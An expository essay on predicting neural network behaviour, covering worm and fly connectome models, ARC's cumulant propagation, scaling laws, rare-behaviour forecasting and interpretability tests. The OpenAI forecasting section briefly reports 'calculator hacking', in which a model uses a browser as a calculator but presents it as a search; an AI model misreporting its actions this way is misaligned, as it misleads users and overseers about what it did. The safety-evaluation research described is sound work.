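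The worm's wiring diagram isn't enough to predict its behaviour, partly because the images show where neurons connect but not what the connections do. Suppose two neurons connect to each other. If both connections excite, activity in one neuron switches the other on, and they may keep each other active. If both inhibit, whichever neuron is active keeps the other quiet. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. People who study the worm don't yet have all the facts needed to build a working model, unlike Jonas and Kording, who had a complete one but couldn't explain it.

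In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the head of the worm *C. elegans* one at a time and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from what a model based on the worm's wiring predicted. One cause is that neurons also release signalling molecules that can affect cells they aren't directly connected to.

Researchers can fill some of the gaps by fitting a model to other data. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues joined a simulation of 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body, which then followed a zigzag path towards food much as a worm does. They had adjusted the connection strengths to match recordings of neural activity, so the behaviour did not come from the wiring alone.

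Work on the fruit fly's visual system has been more successful. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model using the connections in the fly's connectome and trained its unknown parameters so that it could detect motion. The model's neurons then responded to images in ways that broadly agreed with 26 earlier experimental studies. This required both the wiring and a correct guess about what the circuit computes, which is Marr's computational level.

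### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

If knowledge of a mechanism provides a shortcut, its benefit should be measurable. Jason Gross and colleagues measured it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small Transformers to output the largest of several numbers, each from 0 to 63. With four numbers there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of its internals, but each additional number makes this proof 64 times as long.

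A shorter proof uses the mechanism. These networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most attention. A researcher can calculate from the weights how much attention might go to smaller numbers, and how reliably the network copies each number. The proof considers the numbers a few at a time, which takes roughly 64³ (262,144) cases, and the result holds for every input. The researcher must assume the worst wherever the proof leaves out details, so the guaranteed accuracy is usually lower than the real accuracy.

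Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more knowledge of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of it gave a tighter bound. Such proofs are a useful test of an explanation because the result doesn't depend on how convincing a reader finds the explanation.

Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues used the same test on networks trained to combine the 120 permutations of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, whereas earlier explanations gave no useful bound. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after division. They found that one layer approximates an integral by summing the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, one for each neuron, and used this to bound the layer's behaviour.

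All these networks are tiny, and Gross and colleagues identified a problem that is likely to get worse with size. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each adding or subtracting 0.01. A proof has to allow for a total error of 1, even though the total will usually be about 0.1 or less if the signs are unrelated. Over several layers, these allowances can grow until the proof guarantees nothing. An estimate that doesn't have to be certain can avoid this problem by treating the left-out terms as random.

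### Cumulant propagation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has developed estimates of this kind. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by a table of weights and applies a fixed function, such as ReLU, to each result. The networks were untrained, with random weights. Each input number was drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

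A tiny network shows the idea and its main source of error. Suppose two neurons in the first layer receive independent standard Gaussian values. After ReLU, each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A neuron in the second layer takes the difference between them, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. Treating this difference as Gaussian gives an average of 0.329 after ReLU, but the true average is 0.282. The estimate is 17% too high because the difference isn't Gaussian. It is zero a quarter of the time, for example, because both first-layer neurons are off. In a wide network, each neuron sums hundreds of activations, and the result is usually much closer to Gaussian.

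*Cumulants* can describe the remaining departures from a Gaussian. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the real distribution departs from one. For example, the third-order cumulant of a single neuron measures how lopsided its distribution is. Groups of neurons also have cumulants, and their number grows quickly with order. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order entries, 16.8 million third-order entries and 4.3 billion fourth-order entries, though many are duplicates.

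The procedure, called *cumulant propagation*, works as follows:

1. Choose the highest order to track, K. A more accurate estimate needs a larger K.
2. Start with the cumulants of the input. Each input number has a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are zero.
3. At each table of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. The new means are weighted sums of the old means, each covariance uses two sets of weights, and so on. This step adds no error of its own.
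4. At each ReLU, approximate. For K = 2, treat each neuron as Gaussian with its current mean and variance, and calculate its mean and variance after ReLU. For two different neurons, multiply their covariance by the average slope of ReLU at each. A neuron with a mean of zero is on half the time, so its average slope is ½, and a covariance of 0.1 between two such neurons becomes 0.025. For higher orders, a longer formula combines the cumulants with the coefficients of ReLU written as a sum of polynomials, and the procedure keeps only the larger terms.
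5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each layer, and return the means at the output.

ARC had published the general method in 2022, but Wu and colleagues found that a naive version was not accurate enough. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, where n is the width of the network, so the dropped terms that involve only different neurons shrink as the network gets wider. But a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink, so dropped terms that involve the same neuron more than once don't shrink either. The improved version calculates these terms separately and more precisely. When K is odd, it also tracks one summary number from the next order up. When the researchers removed these two changes, the error stopped falling with width.

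### Cost and accuracy

Let ε² be the target mean squared error. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, so the total is of order n²/ε². For a fixed depth, cumulant propagation has a squared error of order 1/nᴷ, and its basic version takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. Because K must be a whole number, rounding it up can add a factor of n to the operation count, so the guaranteed bound is also of order n²/ε². From third order upwards, the cumulants can be stored in a compressed form that reduces this bound by a factor of n, to order n/ε². With a width of 256 and ε² = 1/65,536, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 17 million operations instead of 4.3 billion.

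The theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs are Gaussian.
- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU.
- The target ε can shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For the faster version, ε² must also be at most of order 1/n².
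- The error is an average over random networks, so an unusual network may do worse.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its algorithms' estimates for ReLU networks with averages over 17 billion samples per network. For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was about 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons measure computation in arithmetic operations, and the paper notes that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in real time because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

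The method's main weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. With K = 3, doubling the depth would make this error eight times as large, while the error from sampling stays the same.

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened this problem to the public in 2026. ARC expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. The networks in that phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The organisers made the second-phase networks wider and shallower, at 1,024 neurons by 16 layers, to give cumulant methods a better chance. The second phase closes on 17 October 2026.

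The weights were still useful to contestants who sampled. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a forum survey that a contestant wrote with help from a language model, describes a team that used a quick Gaussian calculation to find neurons that are almost always on or almost always off. The team worked out the effects of those neurons directly and used its samples on the uncertain ones. According to the survey, the advantage of ARC's third-order method over sampling was 46 times for 4 layers but only 1.3 times for 32. Nobody has reviewed these figures, and the leading contestants had not published their methods.

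### Estimating rare events from weights

Sampling is particularly bad at estimating the probability of rare events. If something happens on one input in a million, 5,695 samples will miss it more than 99% of the time and give an estimate of zero. If it appears once in the samples, the estimate is 176 times too high. Wu and colleagues point out that when the probability is below one over the number of samples, guessing zero has a lower average error than sampling.

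One test of the method used networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers, followed by a unit that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. Tracking third-order cumulants took about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. For probabilities around two in a million, the typical error was less than 30% of the true value. The method remained better than the alternatives down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million, below which no method was much better than guessing zero.

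Third-order cumulants help in estimating rare events because a slightly lopsided distribution can have a much thicker tail. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.135%. With a third-order cumulant of 0.1, the usual correction raises this to about 0.194%, an increase of more than 40%. In another comparison, the researchers ran samples through most of the network, measured the mean, variance and third-order cumulant just before the last unit, and extrapolated from them. This method was better than counting rare events but less accurate than calculating the cumulants from the weights. Forecasters can also extrapolate to rare events from a model's outputs alone.

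ARC aims to find dangerous behaviour too rare to appear in tests, and to train networks to avoid it. Training on these estimates is possible in principle because they change smoothly with the weights. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### The matching sampling principle

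ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposed in 2025 that something similar should be possible for every kind of network. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that each network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that can do at least as well as sampling for any setting of the weights, given some explanation not much longer than the list of weights. For example, the estimator must match the average error of 10,000 sampling runs in about the time those runs would take.

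The principle as first stated allowed the explanation to simply be the right answer. ARC therefore requires the explanation to be fixed first and then to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. People need not be able to understand the explanation, because an algorithm will use it.

"Mechanistic" has no exact definition, but ARC's working rule is that an estimator must never assume that cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has. ARC's example is estimating how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Each such number scores +1 and every other number scores −1. If a check of 1,000 numbers finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, sampling gives an estimated average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator treats the unchecked numbers as averaging zero unless someone supplies a structural reason for an imbalance. Without such a reason, its estimate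 is 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero.

The evidence for the principle so far comes from special cases, mainly wide random networks of fixed depth. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold because it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. They don't know whether any such method can match sampling for very deep random networks, or for narrow ones as the permitted error shrinks towards zero. The principle is only a claim that a good explanation exists, so to use it, someone would still have to find the explanation with reasonable effort.

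Trained networks are harder, and ARC has no method that works for them in general. According to ARC, cumulant propagation starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the simplest departures from it. Training can make particular high-order departures important, but the procedure would leave them out. ARC reported partial progress in 2025 on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained.

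Earlier experiments on trained networks relied on running the networks on inputs. In 2025 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the probability of rare outputs from small trained Transformers. Their best method used the network's gradients to find inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrected the estimate for that selection. A method that extrapolated from internal activations did worse. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, reports that methods with access to the internals still beat naive sampling.

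ARC hopes to extend its method by following a network through training and recording each piece of structure as it appears. One reason is that someone could deliberately scramble the finished weights, and ARC thinks analysing them would then be hopeless in the worst case. A record of training might avoid this problem because it would begin before there was anything to hide. ARC has not yet worked out how to describe the structure it would record, and acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example.

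## Predicting neural networks from their observed behaviour

Researchers do not yet have a general method for predicting a large trained network's behaviour from its weights, so they base most predictions on the outputs of that network or similar ones. Some study a single language model much as a psychologist studies a person, while others look for equations that hold across many models.

### Black-box investigators and machine psychology

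In *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (2022), Buck Shlegeris compared research on networks' internals to neuroscience and wanted more people to do the equivalent of empirical psychology. Investigators would spend a lot of time with a model and run small experiments, such as testing whether it correctly completes "Grass is green, egg yolk is". They would alter a text to see whether the model depends on a superficial cue, and look for natural-seeming text that makes it do something strange. Shlegeris thought this would help his own research on internals, because a network's internals are much easier to understand when someone already has a good idea of the behaviour to explain.

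A commenter, William_S, suggested that investigators test their skill by predicting, for example, which tasks in a large benchmark a model would manage, or what percentage of its answers to a prompt would have some property. Shlegeris liked the idea but thought these questions might be too hard and high-level for much of what interested him. He preferred questions like how much less reliably a model repeats a name that appeared 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier instead of 50. Advance predictions of either kind would answer Chomsky's complaint about Skinner, that explaining a remark only after hearing it predicts nothing.

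*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) gave the wider field its name. It recommends testing the hypothesis that a model has some ability with experiments where the model should behave differently if it lacks that ability. A good control rules out other explanations for a success. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model can have an ability and still make mistakes, as people who can add sometimes do. The approach suits commercial models whose weights are secret, and it takes little more effort as models grow.

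Findings from observed behaviour can quickly become outdated. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, made some of the same reasoning errors as people, but Hagendorff and colleagues cite several studies in which later models mostly avoided these errors. The later models may reason better, or their training data may have included the classic test questions.

Asking a model about itself is simpler but less reliable. Answers to personality questionnaires change with the wording of the prompt, and *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' descriptions of themselves don't match their behaviour. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) recommends publishing every behavioural result with a "sensitivity profile" that records how much the result depends on details such as prompt wording. It also recommends repeating tests over time, because a company can change the model behind an interface. It leaves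 open when an as-if objective is stable enough to use for prediction, which was also the difficulty with Friedman's billiard player.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

*Scaling laws* are generalising statements about whole families of networks. They predict a model's loss, which is the average negative log-likelihood of the next token, from the model's size and the amount of text it trains on. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of each. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the form that most researchers now use, named after their model Chinchilla:

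L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data. The other four constants determine how fast the two avoidable parts of the loss shrink.

Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the five constants to the results. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the procedure. For any choice of constants, a computer compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. It penalises small errors by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd training runs can't dominate the fit. It adjusts the constants to reduce the total penalty. Because this search can stop at a mediocre answer, the computer repeats it from 4,500 starting combinations and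 keeps the best result.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They can be used to compare Chinchilla with Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model. Both models are far larger than any in the fit, and they took roughly the same amount of computation to train.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
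| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

The formula predicts that Chinchilla, the smaller model, will do better than Gopher, because Gopher had too little data for its size. The predicted gain is small, with the typical probability given to the correct next token rising from about 13.6% to 14.4%. Chinchilla did do better. It also scored 67.5% on a broad exam of school and professional subjects, compared with about 60% for Gopher, but the formula gives no way to calculate either score.

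The law also implies how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size N and training data D. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives the usual rule that training takes about 6ND operations. Combined with the law, this rule implies that the best N grows as computation to the power β/(α + β). With the published constants, the best model for ten times the computation is 2.8 times as large and is trained on 3.5 times as much data. Under Kaplan's earlier law, it would be more than five times as large and trained on less than twice the data. Later researchers traced most of the disagreement to which parameters and operations Kaplan's team had counted and how it had tuned its small models.

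Chinchilla's constants had problems too. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and found that the constants fitted it poorly, apparently because the original search had stopped too early. Their own fit has E = 1.82 and β = 0.37. It predicts losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla is still ahead, but by half as much. The new fit also leaves less room for improvement, because its lowest achievable loss is 1.82 rather than 1.69.

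### How well the laws hold in 2026

Scaling laws do fairly well on Woodward's test, because researchers set N and D themselves and check whether the loss changes as predicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but calls it an empirical regularity that may break down beyond current experience. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents need not be universal and that the form of the equation may be an artefact of fits with too little freedom.

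Recent tests give some support to that warning. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reanalysed the reconstructed Chinchilla data, which cover 245 combinations of size and data. It fitted the formula and two black-box methods, kernel regression and a small neural network, to 80% of the runs. Both black boxes predicted the remaining runs better than the formula did. But the test runs were chosen at random, so most resembled runs used in the fit. The black boxes that Andrews and colleagues tested also predicted better on familiar gambles but not on new ones.

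Chinchilla's formula is also less accurate when it extrapolates. In one set of runs in *Skaling* (2026), it explained 99.5% of the variance, but its error on the runs farthest outside the fitted range was about three times its error within that range. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid of model sizes and data amounts, the error on those distant runs increased by another factor of four. The paper's modified equation had about half the error within the fitted range, but when fitted to the full grid it was hardly more accurate far outside that range.

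Whether a law is good enough also depends on what it is used to predict. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) found that Chinchilla's form consistently extrapolated loss better than a simple power law like Kaplan's. But for models that match images with captions, Chinchilla's form failed to predict the best model size, while the simple power law remained accurate.

### From loss to particular abilities

A model's loss can fall smoothly while some ability rises suddenly. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of a sum right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 80% to 90% and then 95%, its chance of getting the whole sum right rises from 11% to 35% and then 60%. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many reports of "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear abruptly in large models, result from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026),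 choosing the score carefully removes some but not all of the irregularity, and performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on the relation between loss and task performance. They found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could reverse or remove a trend. Whether a trend holds seems to depend partly on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their loss is equal, even if their sizes and designs differ.

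Another option is to replace the fixed equation with a neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained one to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to loss. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But the network is itself a black box, so it doesn't give a readable rule for its predictions.

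### Predicting one test from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used the benchmark scores of about 100 public models, which took less computation than training new ones. Three combinations of these scores, treated as measures of general capabilities, captured about 97% of the variation among the models. Model families differed in how capable they were for a given amount of training computation, but within a family, capabilities rose steadily with the logarithm of computation.

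To predict performance on a new task, the researchers assumed that each step up in capability multiplies the odds of success by a constant. If the constant is 7, a model's success rate rises from 2% to 12.5%, 50% and then 87.5% over three steps. The curve predicts the jump to 50%, which someone who saw only the first two figures might not expect. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted several supposedly emergent abilities in stronger ones. The method also predicted, from GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, how well it would do as an agent carrying out tasks in several steps. It should work less well for a model trained specifically to pass those simpler tests.

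In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. They defined 18 scales for what a question demands, such as subject knowledge, attention or logical reasoning, and had a language model rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model that reasons well but knows little chemistry should do well on a hard logic puzzle but badly on a simple question about an obscure compound.

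A predictor that used only these ratings was right about 88% of the time on held-out questions for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because if a model answers 75% of the questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 75% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the predictor outperformed others built directly on the questions' text, especially on tasks and benchmarks outside the training data. Like Tolman's cognitive maps, the scales summarise many past results without locating the ability in the network.

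### Forecasting rare behaviours

An average score may be of little use to a developer who is worried about one dangerous answer in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, noticed that a query which looks safe when tried once usually still has some small probability of producing the bad behaviour. They called this the query's elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

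1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each of several hundred test queries, either from repeated answers or from the probabilities the model gives to its outputs.
2. Keep the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

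Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. The assumption that the exponent keeps shrinking by the same fraction comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples.

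Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, the average error for the riskiest query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

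Those tests mostly concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which can be extremely small. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word, the average error was only a factor of 1.5. However, every test assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the earlier ones, whereas people trying to misuse a model will change their queries when the old ones fail. The tests also didn't go beyond a thousandfold increase.

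Other methods search for rare outputs and then correct for the search. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, draw answers from an unsafe version of the model and reweight them by how likely the real model is to give them. They can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, far fewer than ordinary sampling needs.

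*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only prompts and responses. The method approaches a rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. For example, if a tenth of prompts produce a fairly long answer, and a tenth of those produce a very long one, the probability of a very long answer is 1%. The method estimated the probability of runaway answers from 12 models with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often real users will meet the behaviour.

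### OpenAI's forecasts for a new model

OpenAI has done something close to what Shlegeris's commenter suggested, on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed the model's last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. They used the share of replacements with a given fault to forecast how often the new model would show that fault after release. They finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

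OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of how often models would show particular faults after release. The median error across several releases was a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a fault changed by at least that much, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. They also outperformed OpenAI's earlier method, which used prompts chosen because they had caused problems before.

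The researchers had predicted that their forecasts would be more accurate than the simplest rule, which assumes that every rate stays as it was for the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate for 11 of the 20 faults, but their average score was no better. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed substantially, though this comparison favours them because it includes only cases in which assuming no change was wrong.

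The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation of the tools, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The method also can't measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. One advantage is that a model has trouble telling the conversations it uses from real use.

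### Accurate models that have learned different things

All of these methods assume that a model's past behaviour is a fair guide to the case being predicted. Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen gave an early warning about this assumption in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the last layer. On sentences like those in training, their accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

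The researchers then tried pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. The copies' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. A rule that accepts any second sentence made of the same words works well on the training data, and some copies depended on it more than others. As with the bracket networks, the researchers could not tell from the familiar test which copies these were.

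In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler could also predict orbits, but Newton's law explains them and applies to much else. The researchers trained a Transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' next positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. A network that already represented masses and distances in a usable way should need few examples to learn this.

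The network predicted forces poorly. The researchers also used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit the network's predictions. The formula it found looked nothing like Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. The network seemed to have learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits but not for forces.

One objection is that further training reveals only what a network learns easily, so the network might contain information about forces in a form this test did not detect. It could also usually continue an orbit from the earlier points without using forces. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which allows an agent that optimises only its next step to have very little information about its environment. Vafa's team found something similar in a network trained on the board game Othello, which tended to treat two positions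 alike when they allowed the same next moves. Such positions can lead to different games, so an observer who grouped histories by all their possible futures would separate them.

### Laws for aggregate quantities

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that regularities like scaling laws are the beginnings of a theory they call *learning mechanics*. They point out that nothing in a neural network is hidden, since researchers can record every weight at every step of training. The obstacle is the network's complexity, so they expect simple laws, like the gas law, mainly for aggregate quantities such as average loss.

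Another of their examples is how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Training changes the weights in steps to reduce the loss, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the steps. When a network trains on all its data at every step, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays near that value.

Part of the reason is that, in a valley with constant curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the bottom but get closer each time. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, and they swing further away. The boundary is at 200, which is 2/η. In a real network, the valley's shape changes as the weights swing, and this pushes them towards flatter regions. Researchers have worked out this correction in some detail,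 but they have no full account of why the curvature rises.

Scaling laws are still where Balmer's formula was before physicists could derive it from theory. Simon and colleagues say that nobody can reliably calculate the exponents in advance from the data and the network's design, and they treat doing so as a decisive test for any theory. They also acknowledge that nobody has found a simple law for most aggregate quantities. The theory has had some practical success, though. For example, engineers can use it to set up networks of different widths so that the best learning rate for a small one also works for a large one.

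Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, or that a few components account for most of its performance on a given task. Learning mechanics could show when training produces networks like this. Interpretability researchers also find specific mechanisms for the theory to explain. Simon and colleagues accept that their own theory would be too low-level to explain what a network's parts mean.

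The comparison with physics also suggests a limit. A law for average test error would predict nearly the same error for each of McCoy's 100 copies of BERT. To predict which copies would fail on the swapped sentences, a researcher would have to test each copy on such sentences or find a difference in their internals.

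## Predicting neural networks from their circuits and representations

Researchers looking for an internal difference that would show which copies of BERT fail on swapped sentences would usually start with a claim about what a particular component does. Cumulant propagation works without assigning a role to any component.

### Testing a mechanism by ablation and value-swapping

To build a mechanistic account, a researcher finds a component that seems related to a behaviour, proposes what it does, then changes it and compares the result with what the proposal predicts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) for line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Many texts, such as old emails, have lines of a fixed maximum width. A model that continues such a text has to track how many characters the line has used, although it receives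 only tokens, which have no visible length. In the main example, a line holds 50 characters and 42 are taken. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model correctly starts a new line.

The researchers found ten features, each active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. These features trace a twisting curve in a six-dimensional part of the model's activations, and the position along the curve gives the count. Two tests supported this account.

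The researchers first ablated the six-dimensional part by setting it to zero, and for comparison did the same to parts chosen at random. If the part holds the character count, removing it should harm the prediction of line breaks and little else. As expected, the model's loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break.

The second was *value-swapping*, which means replacing an internal value with the one the model would have on a different input. The researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count. The model's line-break predictions then changed as if the line had that many characters. Swapping is a more exact test than ablation because it checks a prediction of the specific new behaviour, whereas ablation shows only that something gets worse.

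The rest of the mechanism compares the count with the width of earlier lines. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up, at a slight offset, with a similar curve for line width, so the match is closest when the line is nearly full. One such head gives about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. The model's late layers represent the space left and the length of the next word along separate directions, and a flat boundary divides the words that fit from those that don't. On real text this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, which means that a randomly chosen true line break had a 91% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-break. Guessing would give 50%.

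Passing these two tests doesn't show how a model will respond to a new kind of input, because other components may then become active, or the same component may do something else.

### Inputs that fool the model

Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism they had found to design inputs. The heads that detect the end of a line do so by attending to the previous line break, so anything else they attend to should disrupt the estimate. The researchers inserted "@@", which appears in listings of changes to code, into ordinary prose. The heads attended to it, and the model's prediction of the line break became less accurate. Several other pairs of characters common in code had a similar effect, though most pairs had much less. The researchers call these inputs visual illusions.

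This is a real prediction about unfamiliar inputs, since prose rarely contains "@@". Someone without access to the internals could have found the same failure only by trying very many strings. But the result doesn't measure how often the model misplaces line breaks in normal use. The prediction seems to have depended mainly on knowing where the heads attend, and much less on the geometry of the curves.

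### Attention patterns that predict a rule

Li and colleagues provide a broader test. They trained many networks to classify strings of brackets, so they could check a forecast for each network. A string breaks the nesting rule at any position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, such as the third bracket in "())(". The researchers looked at how much attention each head gives to every position when the network reaches the end of the string. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated the violating positions from the others in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

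None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

The researchers also compared the heads with a simpler predictor that used only the training settings, such as the number of layers. When they split the networks at random into fitting and testing sets, the settings predictor had an AUC of 0.95 and the heads 0.85. When they instead held out every network with a particular combination of settings, the settings predictor fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the heads scored 0.73. Examining the heads was therefore useful mainly for predicting the behaviour of kinds of networks that were not in the fitting set.

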